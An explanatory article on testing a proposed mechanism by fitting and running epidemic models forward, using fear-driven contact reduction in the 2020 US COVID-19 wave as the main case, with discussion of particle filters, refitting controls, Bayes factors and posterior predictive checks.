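# Testing a proposed mechanism by running a fitted model forward, and what a better forecast score does not show

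## Fitted models, hidden processes and forward simulation

A mechanistic model is a set of equations or rules whose terms stand for real processes, such as infection, recovery or learning. To test an explanation, scientists write the proposed cause into the model, adjust the unknown numbers until the output matches recorded data, then run the model forward and check whether it produces the pattern they want to explain. They also rank models by how well they forecast, and many take a model's better forecast as support for the explanation built into that model.

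A case from the COVID-19 pandemic shows most of the difficulties. In the spring of 2020, deaths in many US states rose sharply to a peak and then fell slowly. Standard epidemic models assume that people keep meeting at the same rate, and they predict a faster fall. In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) explored the explanation that people cut their contacts when they notice deaths and relax as deaths drop, which keeps the virus circulating. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models to deaths in 20 US locations, with and without this behavioral response, and including the response improved the fit in at least 18 of them. But death records don't count contacts or infections, so the argument depends on a model of both.

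### The parts of a partially observed model

*Informing policy via dynamic models* (Wheeler, Rosengart and colleagues, 2024) breaks such a model into a starting state, a process model and a measurement model. The process model specifies how the hidden state changes from one moment to the next, and the measurement model specifies how that state produces the recorded numbers. Statisticians call the whole a partially observed Markov process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one.

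For an epidemic the simplest process model is the SIR model, which sorts a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$). Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, give it as

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the recovery rate, so a value of 0.1 per day means that people stay infectious for ten days on average. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. The ratio $\beta/\gamma$ is the basic reproduction number, $R_0$, which is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.1$, $R_0$ is 3.

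Infections grow as long as $R_0 S/N$ is above 1. With an $R_0$ of 3, they peak when a third of the population is still susceptible, then fall because too few people are left to infect. In these equations, only this depletion of susceptible people can stop an epidemic from growing.

Fear of death adds another brake. In the simplest version that Weitz and colleagues studied, transmission depends on the current daily death toll $d$:

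$$\beta(t)=\frac{\beta_0}{1+d/d_c},$$

where $\beta_0$ is transmission before anyone reacts and $d_c$ is the toll at which transmission halves. Each case then infects about one other person when $R_0/(1+d/d_c)=1$, that is, when $d=d_c(R_0-1)$. With an $R_0$ of 3 and a $d_c$ of 50 deaths a day, deaths settle for a while near 100 a day. If they fall below that, people relax and infections pick up; if they rise above it, people withdraw. Almost everyone may still be susceptible while this goes on, which is why the decline can be so slow.

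The measurement model for case counts can be as simple as a reporting rate. In their work on cholera in Haiti, Wheeler and colleagues let the weekly count vary at random around a fixed fraction of that week's new infections, and estimate the fraction. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records instead, and takes hospitalizations to be a fixed fraction of the infections some days earlier. *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020) lets the fraction change over time, because testing expanded during the pandemic and a country that tests more finds more of its infections.

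An error in the starting state is sometimes minor, but not always. The 2025 paper *Estimating Unobservable States in Stochastic Epidemic Models with Partial Information* simulates what happens when an expert supplies a wrong initial estimate of undetected infections. Incoming data soon correct the estimate if the expert admits to being very unsure, but the correction takes a long time if the expert states the wrong figure with complete confidence.

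The same structure applies outside disease modelling. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a standard model of a person choosing between two slot machines. The hidden state is the value the person attaches to each machine, which starts at zero. After each play, the process model moves the played machine's value a fraction of the way towards the payout. Another rule turns the two values into a probability of choosing each machine, and the experimenter records only the choices.

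### What fitting does

Some of a model's numbers come from outside evidence. Fitting the model means finding values for the rest that bring its output close to the data. Pant and colleagues, for instance, fixed the average infectious period at ten days and estimated $R_0$, the death rate, the initial prevalence and the strength of the behavioral response from the death curves.

Least squares and likelihood are two ways to measure how closely a model fits the data. Least squares adds up the squared gaps between the model's curve and the observations. The likelihood is the probability of getting exactly the observed data if the model, with a given set of parameter values, were true. Suppose a clinic reports 6 cases in a week and counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent events. The probability of seeing 6 cases is about 0.10 if the model's average for that week is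 4, and about 0.16 if the average is 6. Based on that week alone, maximum likelihood fitting would give an average of 6, but the parameter values must also fit every other week.

When there is a hidden state, many hidden histories could have led to the same reports, and the likelihood has to add them all up. For $T$ observations $y_1,\dots,y_T$, hidden states $x_0,\dots,x_T$ and adjustable numbers $\theta$,

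$$L(\theta)=\int f(x_0;\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{T} f(x_n\mid x_{n-1};\theta)\,f(y_n\mid x_n;\theta)\;dx_{0:T}.$$

The three factors are the starting state, the process model and the measurement model. For most realistic epidemic models, nobody can solve the integral on paper, so modelers estimate it by simulation with a particle filter. They create thousands of copies of the hidden state and run each one forward a week with its own random draws. They then weight each copy by how probable it makes that week's report, and draw a new set of copies in proportion to the weights. The average weight is an estimate of that week's contribution to the likelihood.

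The filter corrects the copies every week, so the likelihood is a product of one-step-ahead probabilities, each for one week's report given all earlier reports. A model can do well by this measure and still drift away from the data when it runs for a year without correction.

Fitting also does not change the form of the equations. If frightened people changed the course of the epidemic and the equations have no term for them, the search will still return a best set of numbers, but those numbers will have absorbed some of the effect of the missing term.

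### Fitted curves, forecasts and scenarios

Fitted curves, forecasts and scenarios look much alike on a graph. A fitted curve covers the period whose data the modeler used to set the model's parameters, so it matches those data partly because the modeler adjusted it to. A forecast gives probabilities for observations that the model has not yet been fitted to. A scenario is a model run under a stated condition, such as a vaccination campaign or an end to distancing.

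Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, distinguish forecasts from scenario projections by how they treat uncertainty about assumptions. Forecasters make assumptions too, for example about policy and behavior, but they try to include their uncertainty about them in the forecast's probabilities. Scenario modelers hold some assumptions fixed and usually do not estimate how likely they are. A set of scenarios can therefore become a forecast if someone assigns each one a probability. For example, a model might give a 10% chance of more than 1,000 deaths next month if people stay cautious and a 60% chance if they relax. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that people stay cautious should then forecast a 25% chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

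The weights are hard to determine. Bhatt and colleagues suggest reading the output of epidemic models as scenarios, because policy adapts so quickly to the epidemic. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. In the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the epidemic modeler Marc Baguelin reserves "projection" for a run in which present conditions stay constant, whereas Runge and colleagues apply the word to any scenario. Anyone can test a forecast against later events, but a scenario whose condition never came about has no outcome to compare it with.

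### Where a forward run begins

A modeler can run a fitted model forward from the initial conditions, setting the state at the start of the epidemic and letting the equations run through the whole period and beyond. Another option is to start from the hidden state at the latest observation, as inferred from all the data so far. The plausible values of that state, with their probabilities, form the filtering distribution, and the particle filter's surviving copies are a sample from it.

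An invented epidemic shows the difference. In a town of 100,000, 1,000 people are infectious at week 0, and each infection lasts one week. $R_0$ is 2, so each week's new infections are $2\times S/N$ times the previous week's. The town records one infection in ten. The model gives 198 reports in week 1 and 384 in week 2, which match the town's records. Then storms, which the model does not include, keep people at home for two weeks and halve transmission. The town records 358 cases in week 3 and 321 in week 4, while the model run forward from week 0 gives 716 and 1,232.

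At week 4, we infer about 3,210 infectious people from the 321 reports. The four weeks' reports total 1,261, so about 12,610 people have caught the infection on top of the original 1,000, and about 86,390 are still susceptible. The table gives the weekly reports from both runs, which use the same equations and $R_0$.

| Week | Run from week 0 | Run from the state inferred at week 4 |
|---|---|---|
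| 5 | 1,816 | 555 |
| 6 | 2,017 | 897 |
| 7 | 1,427 | 1,289 |
| 8 | 602 | 1,521 |
| 9 | 182 | 1,332 |

In week 8, the run from the initial conditions at week 0 has the epidemic nearly over, while the run from week 4 has it at its peak. If transmission returns to normal after the storms, the run from week 4 is right. The run from week 0 has removed tens of thousands of people from the susceptible pool who never caught the disease.

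The better starting point does not correct the process model, though. Suppose fear kept people at home and persists. Transmission then stays halved, and week 5 brings about 277 reports. The run from week 4 predicts 555 because its transmission rule is wrong, even though it started from the right state.

The filter can do this because the process model includes random variation, which lets the hidden state depart from its average path. In a deterministic model, the starting state and the parameters determine the whole future, so the latest data can affect the forecast only by changing one or the other. Wheeler and colleagues make this point about an earlier group of cholera projections for Haiti, all of which began from initial conditions, and attribute part of the projections' failure to that choice.

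A forecast should normally start from the latest inferred state. But when testing whether fear of death can produce a slow decline, a run that begins halfway down the decline is less informative, because the first half comes from the data and not from the model. Researchers therefore distinguish predictive performance, which is how well a model predicts observations given the earlier ones, from generative performance, which is how well it produces the pattern from its own output.

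### What counts as a mechanism

For testing models, a mechanism can be defined loosely as a process that someone proposes as the cause of a pattern. One example is people cutting their contacts as deaths rise. Philosophers have offered many definitions of a mechanism, some of them stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* begins with Stuart Glennan's from 1996, which defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behavior through the causal interaction of its parts.

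A curve can have the right shape without representing a mechanism. Weitz and colleagues point out that an influential early COVID-19 model, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, assumed that cumulative deaths would follow a symmetric, bell-shaped course. Such a curve can be fitted and extended, but no part of it represents anything that people or viruses do. Wheeler and colleagues call models that only learn relationships between recorded variables associative. In a mechanistic model, they say, a change to the real system should correspond to a definite change in the model. A mechanistic model can therefore be used to predict what a vaccine would do, but the prediction is only as good as the causal claims in the equations.

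The contact-cutting term also passes this test in form. Pant and colleagues can recover the standard model by setting the strength of the response to zero, and Hong and colleagues can do so by setting the share of people who keep their distance to zero.

Where the term gets its values also matters. Pant and colleagues distinguish endogenous behavior, which responds to deaths inside the model, from exogenous behavior, which the modeler supplies from outside sources such as mobility records or lockdown dates. Feeding in a recorded fall in contacts may reproduce the death curve very well, but it cannot explain why contacts fell, and forecasting this way requires a forecast of contacts.

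Weitz and colleagues examined behavior using Google's records of people's movements. In their simplest model, contacts keep falling until deaths peak, but in most of the 17 states they examined, movement had begun to increase before the peak. Adding fatigue with distancing brought the model closer to the records, though the simple version had already produced a slow decline without it. The idea that fear changes behavior therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether a fitted model that includes this mechanism reproduces the pattern when run forward. The second is whether a better score for that model shows that the mechanism was at work.

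## Running a model with and without the proposed mechanism

To find out whether a mechanism can account for a pattern, modelers first name the pattern, such as deaths that climb steeply and then fall slowly. They then write two versions of a model, one with the mechanism and one without it, and keep everything else identical, including the stages of the disease and the measurement model. They fit both versions to the same data, run both forward and look for the pattern in each run.

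The version without the mechanism is the control. An ordinary epidemic model may also produce a fairly slow decline if its parameters are chosen well, so a match from the version with fear means little until the version without fear has been fitted just as carefully.

### Refitting and switching off

Setting the mechanism's strength to zero in the fitted model and leaving every other number unchanged does not test the rival explanation fairly, though it is a quick way to get a run without the mechanism.

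In the earlier example, fear holds deaths near 100 a day. Suppose the population is 10 million, the infectious period is six days and one in every 100 infections is fatal. If the modeler deletes the fear term and keeps the other parameter values, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak and about 5,000 people die each day, roughly 50 times the recorded number. But nobody who believed contacts were constant would have chosen those parameter values. They would have fitted a lower fatality rate, a lower $R_0$ or a later start, and come much closer to the record. The model has to be refitted without the fear term to find out how much closer.

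The switched-off run is a poor test of the mechanism, but it is still useful as a scenario. It estimates what would have happened if people had ignored the deaths, provided that the fitted model is right about everything else.

Modelers also have to decide which numbers to adjust in each version. Pant and colleagues held the incubation period at three days and the infectious period at ten days in every version, so that any difference in fit would come from behavior alone. They therefore never gave the version without fear a longer infectious period, which would also have slowed its decline, and they list this as untested.

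### What failure and success show

When a run misses the pattern, the mechanism may be wrong, or another part of the model may be. In an example from Weitz and colleagues, people react to the total number of deaths so far, which never goes down, as well as to daily deaths. Transmission then stays low, and deaths drop quickly after the peak instead of slowly. A modeler who tried only the rule based on daily deaths, in a place with a sharp peak, would see the run fail and might reject fear as an explanation, when the mistake could be the assumption that people forget earlier deaths.

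The signal that people respond to is another such assumption, since a fear model that fails with deaths as its signal might work with cases. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (Ward, Deardon and Schmidt, 2026) lets behavior depend on a weighted mixture of reported cases and deaths, and estimates the weights. It leaves out hospitalizations because the three series rise and fall together too closely to separate their effects.

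A successful run shows that the mechanism could have produced the pattern. How much it raises the mechanism's probability depends on how probable the pattern is under the alternatives, including those nobody ran. Suppose there are three explanations for a slow decline, all equally likely at first: constant contacts, fear and government closure orders. The decline is 100 times as probable under either fear or closure orders as under constant contacts. Seeing it then raises the probability of fear from 33% to about 50%. Someone who compared only fear with constant contacts would have put it at 99%.

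### Fear of death in 20 US locations

Pant and colleagues applied the procedure to the first wave of COVID-19 in the United States, from March 1 to July 1, 2020. Their model adds two groups to the SIR model, people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on and people who have died. The constant-contact version keeps the transmission rate at $\beta_0$ throughout. In the other versions the rate falls as the number of deaths per day, $d$, goes up:

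$$\beta_0e^{-\zeta d},\qquad \frac{\beta_0}{1+\zeta d},\qquad \frac{\beta_0e^{-\zeta d}}{1+\zeta d}.$$

They call these the exponential, rational and mixed forms. $\zeta$ (zeta) sets how strongly people respond. The rational form is the simple formula of Weitz and colleagues, with $\zeta$ equal to one divided by the daily death toll at which transmission halves. If $\zeta$ is 0.02, then at 50 deaths a day the rational form leaves 50% of normal transmission, the exponential form 37% and the mixed form 18%.

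They fitted the model with approximate Bayesian computation. The computer draws parameter values from ranges set in advance, simulates the whole 123 days, and keeps the draws whose death curves come close to the record. It then draws new values near the survivors and applies a stricter limit, for up to ten rounds of 1,000 surviving draws each. No later observation corrects a run, so the method selects for generative performance, whereas the particle filter selects for one-step-ahead prediction. However, the fit covers the decline as well as the rise, so the runs do not predict the slow decline from the early data.

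Pant and colleagues measured the error by dividing the least-squares total by the sum of the squared recorded deaths. A perfect match gives 0, and a simulation with no deaths gives 1. They also estimated Bayes factors to compare versions. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another, with each probability averaged over the model's whole range of parameter values. The averaging matters because the fear model has one more adjustable number, $\zeta$, than the constant-contact model. Its best fit can hardly be worse, since setting $\zeta$ to zero gives the constant-contact model. Averaging lowers the probability of the data under the fear model if most possible values of $\zeta$ fit badly.

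The table gives the median error of each version and the Bayes factor for six of the locations. A Bayes factor above 1 favors the mixed form.

| Location | Error, constant contacts | Error, mixed form | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | 0.029 | 0.013 | 11,551 |
| Indiana | 0.090 | 0.009 | 126 |
| Ohio | 0.069 | 0.006 | 37 |
| New Jersey | 0.043 | 0.015 | 3.7 |
| Iowa | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.51 |
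| New York | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.02 |

The mixed form had the lower median error and the higher Bayes factor in 18 of the 20 locations. On the scale Pant and colleagues use, the evidence was "very strong" in three of them, "strong" in nine and only "positive" in six. The constant-contact curves typically decayed too fast after the peak, and the mixed form's improvement over them was largest in places with long declines, such as Washington and Indiana.

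The results favor constant contacts by about two to one in Iowa, which is close to a tie, and by about fifty to one in New York. The New York result is odd, because people there changed their behavior a great deal. Pant and colleagues point out that deaths there rose and fell almost symmetrically despite those well-documented changes and strict public health measures. They say that a sharp decline might come from a weak response or from one so rapid that it quickly suppressed transmission, and that their models cannot tell which. So the mechanism's failure to improve the fit in New York is not evidence that people there were unafraid.

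The range chosen for $\zeta$ may also have contributed. Pant and colleagues let it vary evenly between 0 and 0.05 in every location, but $\zeta$ multiplies the absolute number of deaths, which is higher in a larger state at the same level of danger. At 500 deaths a day, which New York exceeded in April 2020, a $\zeta$ of 0.005 cuts transmission to 8% of normal under the exponential form, and to less under the mixed form. Nine tenths of the allowed range lies above that value. The Bayes factor averages over the whole range, so it may penalize the fear model in New York for including responses so strong that nobody would have proposed them for such a large state.

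With both versions fitted to the same deaths, the mixed form gave a higher median estimate of $R_0$ in all 20 locations. The median gap was 1.26, with a range of 0.15 to 2.67. The constant-contact model nevertheless gave a larger final epidemic size (the share of the population that catches the virus by the end) in every location. The median gap in final size was 2.96 percentage points, and the largest was 7.87, in Wisconsin.

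Pant and colleagues describe these gaps as the constant-contact model underestimating $R_0$ and overestimating final size, which presumes that the fear model is correct. They did not measure either quantity independently, and the gaps are in the same direction even in Iowa and New York, where the Bayes factors favor constant contacts. On real data, the comparison can show only that the two models disagree, and in which direction.

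### Why constant contacts lower R0 and raise total infections

The constant-contact model must match both a steep rise and a slow fall with a single transmission rate. With the three-day incubation and ten-day infectious periods that Pant and colleagues assume, an $R_0$ of 3 makes infections double about every 6 days at the start and halve about every 9 days at the end. An $R_0$ of 2 slows the halving to about 13 days, but also slows the doubling to about 10. A fit to the whole curve therefore gives a compromise $R_0$, lower than the early growth alone would suggest. With fear in the model, $R_0$ can be as high as the rise requires, because the response to deaths slows the epidemic afterwards.

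If this account is right, the error should come from the data after the peak. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024) provide a check in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*. They simulated 100 epidemics from a model in which people respond to recent deaths, with random disturbances added. They then fitted that model, and one without a response, using the first 60, 120 or 365 days of deaths. At 60 days, the model without a response estimated the transmission rate more accurately than the model that had generated the data, because it had only one number to estimate and people had barely begun to react. With more data, the simpler model's estimates clustered more tightly, but around the wrong value.

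The forecasts for the following year showed the same pattern. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan compared every error with that of the true model fitted to 60 days. When they fitted the model without a response to 60 days, its error was 11% lower than this benchmark. When they fitted both models to 120 days, its error was 93% higher than the benchmark, while the true model's was 36% lower. A with-and-without comparison can therefore favor the wrong model early in an epidemic, and a modeler who relied on it then would have no warning that more data would reverse the result. Even with the true model, the strength of the behavioral response was hard to estimate from less than one full wave.

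The constant-contact model overestimates infections because its waves end only when too few susceptible people remain. Suppose a place with a million residents records 500 deaths in a wave. With constant contacts and an $R_0$ of 2, the wave infects about 80% of the residents, so the model can match the deaths only if fewer than one infection in 1,000 is fatal. If fear turned the wave around, perhaps 50,000 people caught the virus and one in 100 of them died, which gives the same 500 deaths. Pant and colleagues let the death rate vary by a factor of 10,000, so their fit did not rule out the very low death rate that the constant-contact model needs.

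The median gap in final size was only about three points, much smaller than that example suggests, because final size counts infections up to the end of the epidemic, long after July 2020. In these equations people return to normal as deaths disappear, so the virus can spread again for as long as more than $1/R_0$ of the population is susceptible. Fear therefore delays most infections and prevents only those that an uncontrolled epidemic would cause after the susceptible share falls below $1/R_0$.

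Pant and colleagues also prove a theorem about final size. Let $A$ be the share of the population that is eventually infected, and let nearly everyone be susceptible at the start. Dividing the equation for $S$ by $S$ and adding up over the whole epidemic gives

$$\ln(1-A)=-\frac1N\int_0^\infty \beta(t)I(t)\,dt\;\ge\;-R_0A.$$

The inequality holds because fear can only lower $\beta(t)$ below $\beta_0$, and the total time people spend infectious is proportional to the number infected. With constant contacts the two sides are equal. The function $\ln(1-A)+R_0A$ is zero at $A=0$, rises, falls back to zero at the constant-contact final size, and is negative beyond it. The function cannot be negative at the final size with fear, so that final size cannot exceed the constant-contact one.

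The theorem compares two models with the same $R_0$, as when the mechanism is switched off without refitting. After refitting, the constant-contact model has a lower $R_0$, which makes its epidemic smaller. Suppose the constant-contact fit gives an $R_0$ of 2, hence a final size of 80%, and the fear model gives 3.26, which is higher by the median gap. The theorem caps the fear model's final size at 96%, and the epidemic cannot end for good below about 69%, so the fear model's total could be higher or lower than 80%. Pant and colleagues conclude that their analytical results make the double bias "an inevitable mathematical consequence" of ignoring behavior, but the theorem does not cover fitted values of $R_0$ or determine which model has the larger final size after refitting. The evidence for both biases comes from the fits and from experiments on simulated data.

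### Simulated epidemics with a known truth

In those experiments, Pant and colleagues generated death curves from the fear models, using several strengths of response and parameter values fitted to Massachusetts. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the peak, and fitted both the model that had generated the data and the constant-contact model.

The generating model recovered the true $R_0$ and the true final size at every strength of response. The constant-contact model underestimated $R_0$ and overestimated the final size, and both errors grew as the response became stronger. The word "underestimate" is justified here because the true value is known. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that the generating model was bound to fit better. They ran the experiments to show that leaving out the response is enough to cause both errors, even without late reports or misclassified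 deaths.

They showed this for simulated epidemics in which fear affected the spread. The real data from the 20 locations show the same gaps as the simulated data, but other causes of a steep rise and a slow fall might well leave the same gaps. Pant and colleagues generated data only from their fear models. To test other explanations, one could generate data from another cause, such as lockdowns on fixed dates, and check whether the fear model still does better.

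Ward, Deardon and Deeth (2023), in *A Framework for Incorporating Behavioural Change into Individual-Level Spatial Epidemic Models*, came closer to such a test by deliberately using the wrong formula for behavior. They simulated epidemics among 1,000 individuals scattered over a square, who took more care as the number of infectious people rose. They used four formulas for this response, called alarm functions. One was a threshold that switches the response on at a set number of infections, and the other three were smooth curves. Each formula could reduce either people's susceptibility or the distance over which the infection travels, which gives eight models. They then fitted these eight models, and one in which behavior never changes, to every simulated epidemic.

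The model without behavior change fitted badly and never came out best on their model-selection score, which rewards good predictions and penalizes flexibility. The three smooth formulas produced similar curves whichever of them had generated the data. In one case the score picked the true formula in only 25% of the epidemics and a simpler relative of it in 60%. When they fitted the models to only the first eight time steps, the model without behavior change greatly overestimated the peak, while the models with behavior change mostly forecast reasonably well, even with the wrong formula. They conclude that including some response matters more for fit than getting its form right. This is good news for a modeler who wants a usable curve, but it also means that a good fit is weak evidence about how people actually respond.

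They also measured how often a screening method detects behavior change that is not there. The method allows for the possibility that the alarm is exactly zero and tests whether the data support a response. With the exponential formula, it reported no response in any of the 20 epidemics without behavior change, but it also missed the response in all 20 epidemics where the real response was weakest. With a more flexible version of the formula, it detected the weakest response every time but wrongly reported a response in 4 of the 20 epidemics that had none. The method's conclusion about whether behavior changed can therefore depend on the formula, at least when the effect is small.

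A constant transmission rate is also a weak baseline. Beating it shows that transmission changed during the epidemic, which few people doubt about the spring of 2020. *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic* (Ward, Deardon and Schmidt, 2022) therefore includes a stronger baseline in its simulations, a model whose transmission rate follows a flexible curve over time with no stated cause. Such a curve will fit most epidemics, so a fear model that also fits them shows no advantage in fit. The fear model may still have an advantage in forecasting, because it generates its future transmission rate from the infections it predicts, while someone using the flexible curve has to guess how the curve continues.

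### Fear, mandates and season

All three formulas beat constant contacts in most locations and gave similar estimates of $R_0$, which Pant and colleagues take as a reason for greater confidence. This agreement shows that the result does not depend on the exact shape of the curve, but it cannot show that deaths are the cause, because all three formulas assume that transmission depends on today's deaths and recovers as deaths fall.

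The 20 locations are also a selected group. Pant and colleagues started with the 50 states and the District of Columbia and excluded places with too few deaths for a reliable fit or a wave that was incomplete by July. They counted a wave as incomplete if its peak came in the last 21 days or if deaths in the last two weeks still averaged more than 40% of the peak. They also dropped Colorado because of a jump in its records. The screening makes sense, since Osi and Ghaffarzadegan found that behavioral parameters are hard to estimate without a full wave, but it means that the results describe places with one clear wave. A strong response to daily deaths should produce a plateau, yet the sample does not include North Carolina, which Weitz and colleagues rated among the two most plateau-like states.

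The main result does not seem to depend heavily on which locations are excluded. The December 2025 preprint by Pant and colleagues included 30 locations, and the fear models did better in at least 28 of them. The published version also reports a comparison for all 51 locations, with a warning to treat the excluded ones cautiously.

Government orders pose a harder problem than the choice of locations. In a hypothetical epidemic with an $R_0$ of 3 and the same incubation and infectious periods as before, a stay-at-home order cuts new infections to 0.8 per case and keeps them there. Infections double about every 6 days before the order and halve about every 43 days after it. Deaths follow with a lag, rising steeply and then declining slowly. Nobody in this epidemic reacts to the death toll, and the order's effect doesn't depend on it.

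Pant and colleagues say that their response term combines voluntary caution with compliance with policy and cannot separate the two. Other behavioral models share this limitation, including the three in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025). When fitted to nine cities and regions, those three models produced similar curves but sometimes very different values of $R_0$. Officials may issue orders in response to local deaths, and then a term that depends on deaths describes their reaction as well as the public's. But if they act on a neighboring state's outbreak or a national announcement, local deaths are only a stand-in for the cause.

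Seasonal change raises the same difficulty. In the one spring the study covers, the weather warmed, schools closed, and deaths rose and fell within four months. If warm weather reduced transmission while deaths were high, the fitted response would include some of that reduction as if it were caused by caution. Pant and colleagues suggest adding records of how strict each location's policies were, and comparing the models on cases and hospitalizations as well as deaths, to help determine what people were responding to.

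## Choosing the pattern that the simulation must reproduce

To test for the slow decline in COVID-19 deaths, a modeler has to measure it rather than judge it from a graph. One way is to divide the number of days deaths take to fall from their peak to half the peak by the number of days they take to rise from half the peak to the peak. The ratio is 1 for a symmetric wave and above 1 for a wave that falls more slowly than it rises. Statisticians call a number like this a test quantity and write it $T(y)$ for data $y$. A modeler can calculate it the same way from real and simulated data.

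### The posterior predictive check

Fitting usually leaves many sets of parameter values that agree with the data reasonably well. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution $p(\theta\mid y)$ gives the probability of each set given the data. The draws that remained after the last round of fitting by Pant and colleagues are approximately a sample from such a distribution.

A posterior predictive check takes one draw from the posterior, simulates a complete new dataset $y^{\text{rep}}$ of the same length as the real one, and calculates the test quantity. The computer repeats this many times, and the modeler looks at where the real value falls among the simulated ones. The result is often given as a p-value:

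$$p=\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\big)=\iint \mathbf 1\{T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\}\;p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\;dy^{\text{rep}}\,d\theta .$$

The term $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so $p$ is the share of simulated datasets whose test quantity is at least as large as that of the real data. Other possible test quantities given in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) are the maximum of a series and its autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles earlier ones.

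In an invented state, deaths take 12 days to rise from half the peak to the peak and 36 days to fall back to half, so the ratio of fall time to rise time is 3. The deaths are averaged over seven days to smooth out weekend gaps in reporting. A modeler fits the constant-contact model and the fear model to this curve and simulates 1,000 curves from each. Of the constant-contact curves, 2 have a ratio of 3 or more, so $p$ is 0.002. The fear model's ratios run from about 1.5 to 5, and 410 of its curves have a ratio of 3 or more, so $p$ is 0.41.

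A value near 0 or 1 is a sign of misfit. Near 0, the simulations almost never decline as slowly as the real epidemic did, and near 1, nearly all of them decline more slowly. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains that a high p-value only means that the feature would be unsurprising if the model were true. The 0.41 is therefore not the probability that fear slowed the decline. Whether a high p-value supports the model depends on how often a false model would also produce one.

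The modeler has to pass the simulated deaths through the measurement model before calculating the ratio, because late reports and random variation in small counts also change the observed ratio. Each run also has to begin at the start of the epidemic, so that the model must produce the whole wave.

### Patterns that the fit has already used

A simulation will almost always reproduce a feature that the fitting procedure matched directly, so reproducing it is no evidence for the model. Suppose a clinic reports 0, 1, 2, 9, 14 and 10 cases in six weeks, and a modeler fits a Poisson distribution with a constant average. The best fit uses the data's own average, 6, so the simulated datasets will also average about 6. The variance is a better test, because a Poisson distribution's variance equals its average and the fit can't adjust it separately. The clinic's counts have a variance of about 33,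 which the simulations almost never reach, so the model fails this check.

The decline ratio lies between these two cases, because the fits by Pant and colleagues had already used the decline, but only as part of the whole curve. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) notes that posterior predictive checks use the same data to fit the model and to evaluate it, which makes the result overconfident. A calibrated check would give a true model a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. Reusing the data pulls the p-values towards the middle, so false models pass too often.

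A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. In the invented state, the constant-contact model didn't reproduce the decline, even though the decline was in the data it was fitted to. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) treats a failed check as a strong sign of a problem in the model or the computation. It also warns that passing doesn't prove that the posterior is right, since a computation that wrongly collapsed onto the single best-fitting set of values might pass perfectly.

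It is better to check the simulation against data that were not used to fit the model. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) calls this a holdout predictive check, and notes that it is calibrated under standard conditions if the held-out data are independent of the rest. Independent data are hard to find in an epidemic. A modeler could fit the first half of a wave and check the second, but the second half depends on the first. Another state's wave is a better choice, though not a fully independent one in the spring of 2020, when the states shared the season and much of the news.

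### What one match is worth

If the mechanism and a rival are the only candidates, a match changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{mechanism}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{mechanism})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{rival})}\times\frac{P(\text{mechanism})}{P(\text{rival})}.$$

Suppose 90% of runs with the mechanism give a decline ratio above 1.5, and 60% of runs with the rival do. Finding a ratio above 1.5 in the real data then multiplies the odds of the mechanism over the rival by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, the mechanism's probability rises from 50% to 60%. A ratio of 1.5 or below would have been stronger evidence, because it would have multiplied the odds by 0.1/0.4 and lowered the probability from 50% to 20%.

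A stricter pattern can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose the modeler requires a ratio between 2.8 and 3.2, which the mechanism produces 15% of the time and the rival 1%. A match is now less likely under both, but it multiplies the odds in favor of the mechanism by 15, raising its probability from 50% to 94%.

These probabilities have to describe what each model would produce before it is fitted to the pattern. To estimate them, a modeler draws parameter values from ranges that seemed plausible beforehand, runs the model for each draw, and counts the runs that show the pattern. Statisticians call these runs prior predictive simulations, and they are easy to get wrong. In *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood*, Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman simulated a task in which people pump up a balloon for a growing reward and lose it if the balloon bursts. With the standard parameter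 ranges, some simulated participants averaged up to 200 pumps, while the real participant never went beyond 10. The simulation had left out the bursts, which end a trial, and the numbers became reasonable once they were included. Kennedy and colleagues recommend such simulations for learning what data a model leads one to expect, and do not propose them as a way to choose between models.

### What the model could not have fitted

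In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argued that psychologists were wrong to gain confidence in theories with adjustable parameters just because the theories fitted data closely. They said that a reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule them out, and whether any of them were likely in the first place.

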